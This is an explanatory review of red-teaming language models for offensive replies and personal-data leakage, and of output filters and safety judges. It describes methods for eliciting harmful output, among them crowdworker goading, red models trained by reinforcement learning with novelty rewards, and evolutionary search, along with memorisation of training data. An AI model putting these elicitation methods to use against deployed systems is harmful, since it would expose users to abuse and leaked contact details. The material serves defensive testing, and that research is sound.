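# Red-teaming language models for offensive content and personal-data leakage, and filtering their output

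## The two harms, the test and the filter

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it, a small piece at a time, from patterns in an enormous body of existing text. Chatbots, email assistants and AI search summaries run on such models. Developers test them for many failures, and two of the oldest are offensive content (slurs, insults, sexual harassment) and the disclosure of personal data, such as a stranger's private phone number. This testing, usually called red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that developers find the failures before users do. A common response is to add an output filter, which inspects generated text and can block it, replace it or redact part of it before the user sees it.

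The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. By the 1960s, the US armed forces were using "red team" for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the American side (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security later adopted the idea. A US executive order on AI then defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues complain that this definition doesn't specify which flaws to look for or who should look. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define red-teaming as a process in which testers probe the model for harmful outputs and developers then update it to avoid them.

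### Where the abuse and the phone numbers come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the example of "Mary had a little": a trained model gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, although "the" is a far commoner word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

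Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A model that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) gives the same reply to a prompt every time. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. One prompt can therefore produce ninety-nine harmless replies and then a harmful one, so a tester learns little from trying it once.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the text in the training data more probable. Programs collect most of that text in bulk from public web pages, which include forum quarrels, pornography, company contact pages and old mailing lists. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million pages and classed 4.1% of those from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as toxic. The shares were 2.1% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb, two training sets that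 had already been filtered by keyword. These shares are estimates, and the labelling method missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a set of 491 that experts had labelled by hand.

Training sets also contain many contact details. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten training sets and estimated that C4 holds 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. Some of the phone numbers came from a reverse-lookup site with a separate page for each number. The phone totals may be too high, though. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the Pile, another public training set, holds 38 million phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, wrote stricter detection rules, checked a sample of the matches by hand and estimated roughly 300,000. The two papers' estimates for email addresses in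 the Pile are much closer, at 19.8 million and 12.6 million respectively.

Language models produce insults and personal data in different ways. A model can compose a new insult from the general pattern of insults, without having seen that particular sentence in its training data. A phone number has to be exact, because one wrong digit makes it somebody else's number or nobody's, so a model can reproduce one reliably only if it has memorised that particular string from its training data. Subramani and colleagues measured this kind of memorisation in Pythia, a family of research models whose training data are public. They took 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the data, gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text just before the detail, and let it continue by greedy decoding. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of the details exactly, and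 the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The larger model's rate was nearly 20% for email addresses but only about 3% for phone numbers in the ordinary US format. A casual user would rarely have 80 tokens of the original document, so these figures show what the model has stored more than what a stranger could extract.

### Judging offence and judging a leak

Offensive content has no single definition. Perspective API, an automatic scorer that much of the research relies on, defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts*). Ganguli and colleagues declined to define "harmful" because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and instead had their testers pick the worse of two replies.

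Whichever definition a developer adopts, applying it takes context. Mendu and colleagues separate "toxic" pages, such as one promoting self-harm, from "topical" ones, such as a medical article on preventing suicide. The two share much of their vocabulary but differ in intent. Their own classifier was weakest on hate and violence, and many of its false alarms were pages that merely reported a hateful incident. In a conversation, the context includes what the user has just said, since "Yes, I completely agree" may be harmless or vile depending on the question. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) got poor accuracy from classifiers that were not given the earlier dialogue, and trained one that was. A judge with the exchange and a written policy has most of what the decision requires, though two judges may still disagree about the same text.

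Personal data is information that identifies a particular person or can be used to reach them. The technical literature often calls it personally identifiable information (PII). The legal meaning of "personal data" varies by statute, and under some laws information that is already widely accessible may not count. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped dataset, avoids the term for this reason.

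Whether a reply leaks personal data depends on whether the detail belongs to a real person and where the model got it. A program can easily check whether a reply contains ten digits in the format of a phone number, but it can't determine either of those facts from the reply alone. Subramani and colleagues' detectors flagged 2147483647, a constant programmers use for the largest value of a certain kind of integer, because it begins with 214, a Dallas area code. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) describes a scan of 1.8 million lines of Wikipedia text that found fourteen strings shaped like phone numbers, all of them coincidences and most of them ISBNs.

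A model may output a real, correct email address without having memorised it. The internal emails of Enron, an energy company, became public and ended up in training data. Staff addresses there had the form firstname.lastname@enron.com. A model that has learned this pattern can produce an employee's address from the name alone, so *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) left Enron's own addresses out of its test.

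The opposite mistake is easier to make and probably worse for the person concerned. In November 2026 Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Google's and OpenAI's chatbots were giving out his number for pharmacies and other businesses. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of a report by Eileen Guo for MIT Technology Review, opens with a Reddit user who described about a month of calls from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly sent by Google's AI. A reply that gives a pharmacy's phone number looks helpful, and nobody reading it could tell that the number was private. In the Spanish case the source of the error was still unclear. The model might have memorised the number,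 copied it from a faulty web page during a search, or produced it by chance, and each cause would need a different fix. Researchers call a disclosed detail a verified leak only when they have matched it to a real value in the training data.

### The path of one reply

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the number of the nearest pharmacy. In a typical deployed system the reply passes these points:

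1. **Training.** Long before the question arrives, the developer has chosen the training data, perhaps removed some abuse and contact details from it, and trained the model further to decline certain requests.
2. **Input filter.** A component checks the customer's message and can refuse it before the model runs.
3. **Model.** The system puts the shop's standing instructions in front of the message, often adds documents or search results, and the model generates a draft. A phone number in the draft can come from the training data or from the added documents.
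4. **Output filter.** A second component checks the draft and lets it through, blocks it, replaces it with a stock refusal or redacts the number.
5. **Screen and log.** The customer reads what is left. The system may also record the exchange, which lets staff investigate complaints later but creates another store of personal data.

In red-teaming, a tester takes the customer's place and sends inputs to the model. The model is called the target model, and each input is a test case. A person or a second language model (a red model) writes the test cases. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The failure rate is the share of replies to a stated set of test cases that the judge counts as failures.

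The failure rate that testers report depends on which part of the system they test. Some send test cases straight to the model, bypassing both filters; Feffer and colleagues found that companies sometimes give outside experts versions that allow this. Others test the finished product. The bare model's failures may never reach a customer, and a low failure rate in the product may depend entirely on a filter that another customer of the same model has not installed. Ganguli and colleagues' experiments show how much the failure rate can change without any change to the model. In one set-up, they had the model write sixteen replies, ranked them with a separate scoring model and showed the tester only the two least harmful. This was the hardest of their four systems to break at every model size they tried, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

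Test findings can lead to changes at any stage from the training data to the output. For one chatbot, Perez and colleagues listed possible fixes that included deleting examples from the training data, improving the standing instructions and blocking certain phrases.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can err by passing a harmful reply or by flagging a harmless one. Take 100 replies, of which 10 are truly harmful:

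| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful replies the filter catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, 8 of 17, or 47%. If the system withholds every flagged reply, it also withholds nine harmless replies, which is called over-blocking.

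Precision depends heavily on how common harmful replies are. If only 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the same filter still catches 8 of them, but it also flags 999 harmless ones, so precision falls below 1%.

Mendu and colleagues ran several classifiers on a public test set of 522 toxic and 1,158 non-toxic texts. Perspective API had a precision of 82% and a recall of 55%. Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy), had a precision of 56% and a recall of 81%. The false positive rates work out to about 5% and 29%. Nearly a third of the test set is toxic, a far larger share than most chatbots' ordinary traffic would contain, so both classifiers would have lower precision in use.

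### Origins

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, on a Wednesday in March 2016. Users goaded it into sending racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down. By Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", a phrase that Perez and colleagues later quoted as their reason for automating the search for such failures. Systematic measurement of toxic generation followed in 2020, when Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had five models continue each one 25 times, and scored the results with Perspective API. Non-toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25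 tries between 44% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. If all openings were equally risky, a 50% chance over 25 tries would mean under 3% per try. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model, blocking a list of bad words lowered the 25-try figure only from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

The work on memorisation began with much smaller models. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. They called this unintended memorisation, because the model had retained something that was irrelevant to its task and did not improve its accuracy. To measure it, they planted random "canary" phrases in training data and ranked each one, by the probability the model gave it, among all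 the possible phrases of the same form. A canary's exposure is log₂ of the number of possible phrases minus log₂ of its rank, so a nine-digit number that ranks first out of a billion scores about 30. From models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees, they extracted three of ten real credit card and social security numbers. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in email, memorised much less. A canary planted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, too low to extract. The standard remedies for overfitting did not stop memorisation in their small model, but differential privacy, which limits and blurs the influence of any single training example, did, with some loss of accuracy. In 2021 Carlini and another group of colleagues extracted real people's contact details from GPT-2.

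## Getting a model to produce offensive replies

### Setting the terms of the test

Before testing begins, the developer must decide what counts as a failure, what sort of user the testers will imitate, and who the testers should be. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had testers guess what share of the population would find a reply unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or over half. Google's instructions for adversarial testers, reproduced in *LaMDA* (2022), instead referred them to a written description of unsafe utterances. Testers turn up cases that no policy foresaw, so the developer has to keep refining the definition of failure after testing. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), staff review a campaign's findings and decide which ones break an existing policy and which call for a new one.

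A hostile user tries many openings and keeps the ones that work, so a test that imitates one should search hard for failures, even if the conversations that lead to them are strange. A test of what ordinary users would encounter should look like normal traffic. Perez and colleagues wanted some of both, so they looked for difficult test cases but insisted on natural language, because users wouldn't type the nonsense strings that some other attack methods produce.

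Crowdworkers are available in large numbers, but Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that theirs could judge answers about weapons or drugs. For offensive content, the bigger worry is probably that testers may not share other people's sense of what is offensive. Of the 115 testers who answered Ganguli and colleagues' demographic survey, about two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none reported being under 25. Xu and colleagues used only English speakers in the United States and relied on agreement among several of them, which they warned could miss content that offends minority groups.

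The work also exposes testers to the abuse they provoke. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had managed this problem at technology companies, and adopted much of their advice. The team warned testers in the instructions about what they might see and let them choose subjects within their own tolerance. Other workers reviewed the finished transcripts and couldn't choose the contents, so the team let them preview and skip conversations, paid them by time with no quota, and gave them a chat channel shared with the research staff. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 well-being surveys, with average ratings of 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive" on a scale from 0 to 4. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the survey was voluntary and didn't cover the few hundred people who had written the attacks.

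### People against chatbots

Earlier researchers had asked people to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would miss. Xu and colleagues at Facebook instead asked crowdworkers to goad a chatbot into unsafe replies while keeping the conversation natural. Each conversation lasted 14 turns. The worker marked each of the bot's replies safe or unsafe as it came, and three other people later checked the labels. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD) has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The bots wrote a third of the offensive messages, and nearly four in five dialogues contain at least one offensive reply from the bot.

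Some workers abused the bot and waited for it to reply in kind, while others asked harmless but probing questions. Abuse worked better. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. The rate of offensive replies was about 10% for a chatbot with a safety classifier, 29% for the same chatbot without one, and 90% for a chatbot that the team had set to a hostile style. Xu and colleagues cautioned against treating these figures as an evaluation, because the workers' skill and experience changed during data collection.

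Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the dataset, and *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the development data for a shared research task on evaluating chatbots, including their safety.

Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran a larger campaign. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. At every turn, the tester saw two replies and picked the worse one, which gave the tester two chances to catch a failure. The team used such pairs to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. At the end of each conversation, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

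The testers didn't know which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), with four versions of each size:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it behave as a chatbot;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- rejection sampling, the sixteen-reply set-up described earlier, with the preference model doing the ranking;
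- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other models showed no trend with size. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model did about as well as rejection sampling. The 14 examples made no clear difference, which surprised the team because the examples had reduced toxicity in earlier tests. Those tests used fixed prompts, and a person who adapts to each reply is probably harder to defend against.

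The RLHF result needs some caution because those models were trained to score highly on the same kind of preference model that then graded them. The testers' own ratings, which didn't have this problem, showed no clear trend with model size.

About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks. Some of them kept reusing one template because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each tester's ability. Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by subject. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common aims, but attempts to get help with lying, cheating and similar misconduct succeeded more often, perhaps because they were subtler. The released data contain no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, although staff got offensive replies from the RLHF model this way in informal tests. The crowdworkers alone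 cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack.

### A language model as the tester

Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind, handed the testers' job to a language model. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A red model writes a question.
2. The target model replies.
3. A classifier reads the question and the reply and gives *r*, the probability that the reply is offensive.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It had no safety training beyond a written prompt describing how to behave. Gopher also served as the red model, and a smaller version of it, trained on BAD, served as the classifier. The team tried four ways of writing questions.

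Zero-shot generation uses a prompt with no examples. The red model received only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and continued the list. The team sampled until it had 500,000 different questions. The classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, although the prompt contained no instruction to provoke.

Stochastic few-shot generation reuses earlier questions that drew offensive replies. Before each new question, a program draws five earlier ones at random and adds them to the list in the prompt as examples. A question's chance of selection is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the offensiveness score of its reply and T is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1. The method raised the share of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied as before.

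In supervised learning, the team trained the red model further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through these questions, to limit how closely the model copied them. This method was about as successful as the few-shot method, but its questions were less varied.

In reinforcement learning, the red model writes a question and receives a numerical reward, and training then makes high-reward questions more likely. The reward was

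reward = −log(1 − *r*)

with a fixed −3 for any output without a question mark. An *r* of 0.5 earns 0.7, an *r* of 0.9 earns 2.3, and an *r* of 0.99 earns 4.6, so the reward keeps climbing as the classifier approaches certainty. Left to itself, this kind of training has an obvious end point, because the average reward is highest when the model writes its single best question every time. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which here was the supervised one:

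loss = (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + α × KL(red model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the red model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger α keeps the red model closer to the starting model, which preserves variety but lowers the reward somewhat.

With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The target gave offensive replies when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the red model had converged on variations of that question.

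If a developer sent 1,000 questions, the zero-shot method would yield about 37 offensive replies, on whatever subjects the red model raised. Reinforcement learning would yield more than 400, but some 780 of its questions would mention invisibility. Fixing that one weakness might sharply lower the failure rate while leaving the model's other faults in place. Developers can use difficult questions to learn what a determined user could get out of the model, and varied questions to learn how many separate faults it has. Neither the 3.7% nor the 40% rate measures how often ordinary users would get an offensive reply.

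The team measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a question shares with the others in its set. Reinforcement learning with α at 0.4 roughly matched the crowdworkers' questions in BAD on both variety and success rate. But about 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for zero-shot generation. Of the 100 noun phrases in the generated questions that most often went with an offensive reply, 37 don't appear in BAD.

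The team grouped the 18,444 zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies into 100 clusters by the words they used, which gave the developers specific problems to work on. In some clusters the chatbot had accepted an unethical premise, and in others it had answered personal questions vulgarly. One offensive joke about dyslexia appeared 546 times in the training data.

The method can also miss failures involving groups and topics that were rare in the red model's training text, because the model generates few questions about them. Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly for this reason, and advised developers to look at small groups of failures as well as large ones.

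### Social groups and long conversations

Testers can detect some failures only by comparing many replies, such as a bias that makes a chatbot rude about one group far more often than another. Earlier researchers usually chose the groups to compare, so they could miss any they hadn't thought of. Perez and colleagues had the red model propose the groups instead. It wrote 10,000 group names, starting from a list of 31 protected groups, and 100,000 question templates with a gap for the name, modelled on 20 offensive questions from BAD. The team put each group into the templates and compared the share of offensive replies.

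The target chatbot was often offensive about white men, cis white women and Caucasians, but spoke well of Jainists, Sufi Muslims and people with strong moral values. Perez and colleagues thought the chatbot's own prompt led it to favour minority groups whose values matched those in the prompt. Many of the proposed groups, such as gnomes and people who like brunch, were useless as test cases. The team recommended using the method only to find possible biases for people to review.

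In tests of longer conversations, the red model and the target talked for up to 16 turns, eight each, producing 4,000 dialogues per method. In one version, the red model was instructed to provoke the target subtly. In another, it also saw sample dialogues from BAD in which the bot had been offensive at least seven times. Under every hostile method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The longer an unbroken run of offensive messages, the more likely the next message was to be offensive too.

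One explanation is that a model trained to continue text also continues the tone of the conversation. But selection could produce the same pattern. A dialogue with five offensive replies in a row is usually one in which the red model has found a subject that elicits such replies, and the subject may keep eliciting them whatever the target said earlier. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Perez and colleagues concluded that a system should end an offensive conversation as early as possible, which seems sensible under either one. Testers who use only single questions will miss some failures.

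### Rewarding variety

Chatbots with more safety training than the 2022 target rarely fail when a red model simply writes questions. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues gave a red model one example attack at a time and had it attack OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. About 1% of its attempts succeeded. To attack such targets, a developer needs reinforcement learning or another kind of search, and then has to keep it from repeating a single kind of attack.

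Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, blamed the reward. Neither the offensiveness score nor the KL penalty favours a question that the red model hasn't tried before. They kept both and added terms that do, so that training maximises the average of

R(y) − β·KL − λ·log π(x) + Σ λᵢ·Bᵢ(x)

R(y) is the classifier's score for the reply *y*, and π(x) is the probability that the red model gives to its own test case *x*. The third term is an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable output. The B terms are novelty rewards, so a repeated question gets a lower reward than a new one that works equally well. One falls when the test case shares word sequences with earlier ones, and the other falls when it is close to them in meaning. To measure closeness in meaning, a program turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and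 computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

With this reward, a red model of only 137 million parameters drew more toxic replies from two instruction-following chatbots than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its successful questions were more varied. Making the red model's sampling more random helped much less. The entropy bonus alone also helped little, which suggests that the improvement depends on the record of past attempts.

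Hong and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with safety training. Meta had reported no toxic replies from it on a standard set of prompts, but the new method found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier rated as toxic. The published examples are odd. In one, which scored 94%, the chatbot politely says that a career in medicine is not realistic for the user because it wrongly takes the user to be a language model. Replies like this look more like classifier errors than abuse, and training against a classifier will find the classifier's errors as well as the target model's. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports a separate weakness, which is that rewards for being unlike past attempts encourage variety at first but have less effect as training continues.

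Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, split the task in two. A language model first writes a large and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of whether a reply meets it. A second stage trains the red model to reach those goals. For unsafe replies, the team took the goals from attacks that human testers had written for Anthropic, with 5,000 for training and 654 for testing. During training the red model makes several attempts at each goal, and the reward multiplies up to four quantities:

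R = R(success) × R(example) × R(diversity) × R(length)

R(success) combines the goal's own test with a general score for unsafe content. R(example) is higher when the first attempt is similar to a sample attack for that goal, which keeps attacks for different goals distinct. From the second attempt on, R(diversity) is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. R(length) penalises long attacks, because the red model could otherwise raise its diversity score by padding its text, and because real people are more likely to write short attacks by chance. In the fullest version, the team also subtracted from each embedding the part that reflects the goals, so that the diversity term compared tactics and ignored subject matter.

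The results against GPT-4 Turbo were as follows. A higher diversity score means that the attacks' embeddings lie further apart.

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
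| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding success alone led to almost the same collapse in variety as in 2022. The new method recovered much of the lost variety and kept most of the success. The numbers are rough, however. Each comes from three training runs, and the 69% figure for curiosity has an error of 42 percentage points either way. A reply counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier gave it a high score in any category, so the table covers unsafe content in general, not only offensive language.

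When the team applied a stricter test, checking whether an attack had met its assigned goal, the success rate fell to 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the other versions with generated goals. The red model had mostly learned to trigger the general classifier and largely ignored the assigned goal. The diversity scores aren't fully reliable either. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though their diversity score seemed good.

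Evolutionary search is another way to find varied prompts. A program keeps a collection of prompts, makes altered copies of them, and retains the copies that draw the most toxic replies. A "quality-diversity" search also keeps the collection varied. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) defines quality as the toxicity of the reply and diversity as distinct themes among the prompts. A grid, for example of risk categories against attack styles, can protect weaker themes because each prompt competes only with others in its own cell. However, a grid defined in advance has no cell for unforeseen kinds of attack.

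Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, let groups of similar prompts form during the search. A new prompt joins the nearest group if it is similar enough, and otherwise goes into a reserve from which new groups can start. They compared this program with RainbowPlus, which is grid-based, giving each program seven runs of 1,000 scored replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The two reached similar peak toxicity. RainbowPlus's most toxic prompts were further apart on average, while the new program's fell into more separate clusters. RainbowPlus could therefore suit a developer who wants wide coverage, and the new program could suit one who wants to count distinct weaknesses.

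*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the more successful of its trained red models also tended to produce more varied successful attacks. Successful attacks from an untrained model were still slightly more varied than those from the best trained one.

Still, red models continue to narrow when success is all that training rewards. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a small open model, Phi-4-mini, while also retraining that model to refuse the attacks that had worked. At each checkpoint the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Tava then computed the share of the original variety that remained:

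retention = (sum over behaviours of the mean distance between attacks now) ÷ (the same sum before training)

After 24 updates, retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the attacker's first-try success against the original version of Phi-4-mini had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety first increased to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level, so a developer who checked only the early updates would have missed the later narrowing. Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the statistical intervals less reliable than usual, but all three runs ended with nearly the same retention.

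When an attacker keeps repeating similar attacks, the defending model also has fewer kinds of failure to learn from, as Tava points out. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that protecting a model against many kinds of attack depends on finding many kinds.

### Combining people and programs

In 2024, OpenAI described its red-teaming as a mixture of manual, automated and combined testing. Its own teams set the first priorities based on what they know of a model's abilities, and outside testers then refine or extend those priorities. People contribute a range of problems and examples, and automated methods produce many more attacks. After a campaign, the company turns good findings into automated tests it can rerun on later models.

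Even the automated experiments depend heavily on earlier human work. Perez and colleagues took their classifier's training data, their question templates and their sample dialogues from BAD, and Beutel and colleagues took their goals from human attacks. Without that material, the automated searches would have been less well targeted.

An automated search also finds only the harms its judge can recognise. Perez and colleagues note that a hate-speech classifier will not detect misinformation, however many test cases a red model writes. A human tester can notice a problem in a reply before anyone has a category for it. Tava cites lessons from red-teaming more than 100 products, including that human judgement is essential.

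What counts as offensive often varies from place to place. OpenAI chooses outside testers partly for the languages they speak and their knowledge of regional politics. It also warns that any campaign captures a model's risks only at one moment. Xu and colleagues expected that developers would have to keep updating their methods and data as language and ideas of what is offensive changed.

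## Judging replies and stating a failure rate

The judge that decides which replies are failures can be a person, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model given the policy as instructions. All three make mistakes, which can change the reported failure rate by a factor of two or more.

### People, classifiers and language models

Researchers usually check the other two kinds of judge against people, but people cost the most. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on Upwork, a freelancing site, $20 an hour. At that wage and thirty seconds a reply, reading the 500,000 replies in Perez and colleagues' zero-shot test once would cost about $83,000, and one reading is often not enough because people disagree.

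Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled examples, but judging each reply afterwards takes almost no effort. The classifier produces a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a reply counts as a failure. A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Perez and colleagues advise testers with an error-prone classifier to treat its flags only as candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. They consider missed failures worse than false alarms, presumably because nobody rechecks a reply that the classifier has passed. Classifiers can also be biased, for instance flagging harmless text that mentions particular social groups.

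Some classifiers read only the reply, which is a serious limitation in a conversation. "They should all be sent home" could be about party guests or about immigrants, and a reply that repeats a user's slur may be objecting to it. Perez and colleagues found this weakness in Perspective API and similar tools. They replaced them with a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that also read the earlier dialogue. It scored substantially higher than Xu and colleagues' classifier on F1, which combines precision and recall.

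A language model used as a judge needs no labelled examples. The developer writes down the policy, supplies the conversation and asks for a verdict, and can change the policy by editing the instructions. Each verdict takes one run of the model, which is more expensive than running a small classifier and far cheaper than paying a person. But the developer doesn't know how the model will interpret the policy, and two models may interpret it differently.

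### How far people agree

The plain percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading. Suppose two people each label 95% of replies safe, at random and without reading them. They will still agree on 90.5% of replies. Researchers therefore prefer measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two random raters score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and also works for large groups of raters and graded scales.

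Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks on the same 0 to 4 scale that the attackers had used. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted a 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The team called this poor to fair agreement. Another group of raters could easily have produced a different success rate from the same transcripts.

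Agreement also depends on which model wrote the replies. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix collected 82,256 human harm ratings of replies from eight commercial models. Alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o but only 0.28 for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which covered the four older models, reported 0.80 overall, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was again the lowest at 0.53. The low figures overstate the disagreement, because raters found few seriously harmful replies from these models and mostly disagreed over neighbouring grades, such as "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". A statistic designed for lopsided data gave at least 0.93 for the same models. Still, as models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures will probably be borderline cases, on which people disagree most.

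Some disagreement between raters is a difference of opinion that more careful labelling won't remove. The DICES dataset, built to study this, holds more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one part, according to *GRASP* (2023), every rater judged all 350 conversations, so researchers can compare how different groups of people responded to the same material. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that separating sincerely held beliefs from careless rating or a badly designed task is still hard. This matters when a developer combines ratings, because a majority vote is a reasonable way to cancel out carelessness but carries the risk to minority views that Xu and colleagues warned of.

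### Tests of language-model judges

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six language models judged the same replies to two sets of questions. The first set had 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects. The second had 300 that asked for automated decisions about people or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. On whether a reply was safe, the judges' alpha was 0.60 for the first set and −0.04 for the second, which is no better than chance, even though their verdicts on the second set matched 74% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't be giving it. That reading of "safe" is defensible, and the instructions evidently didn't rule it out.

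The team also translated the replies into five languages and reworded some of them without changing their substance, and the verdicts often changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had an alpha of only 0.34 with itself across rewordings of the same advice. The researchers looked more closely at its English and Hindi verdicts and found that it was better at detecting what a reply contained than at detecting a missing warning. The study had no human labels, so it measures how consistent the judges were but can't show which one was right. Its results are more encouraging for overt abuse than for subtle harms, although agreement on the first set fell to 0.42 in Telugu.

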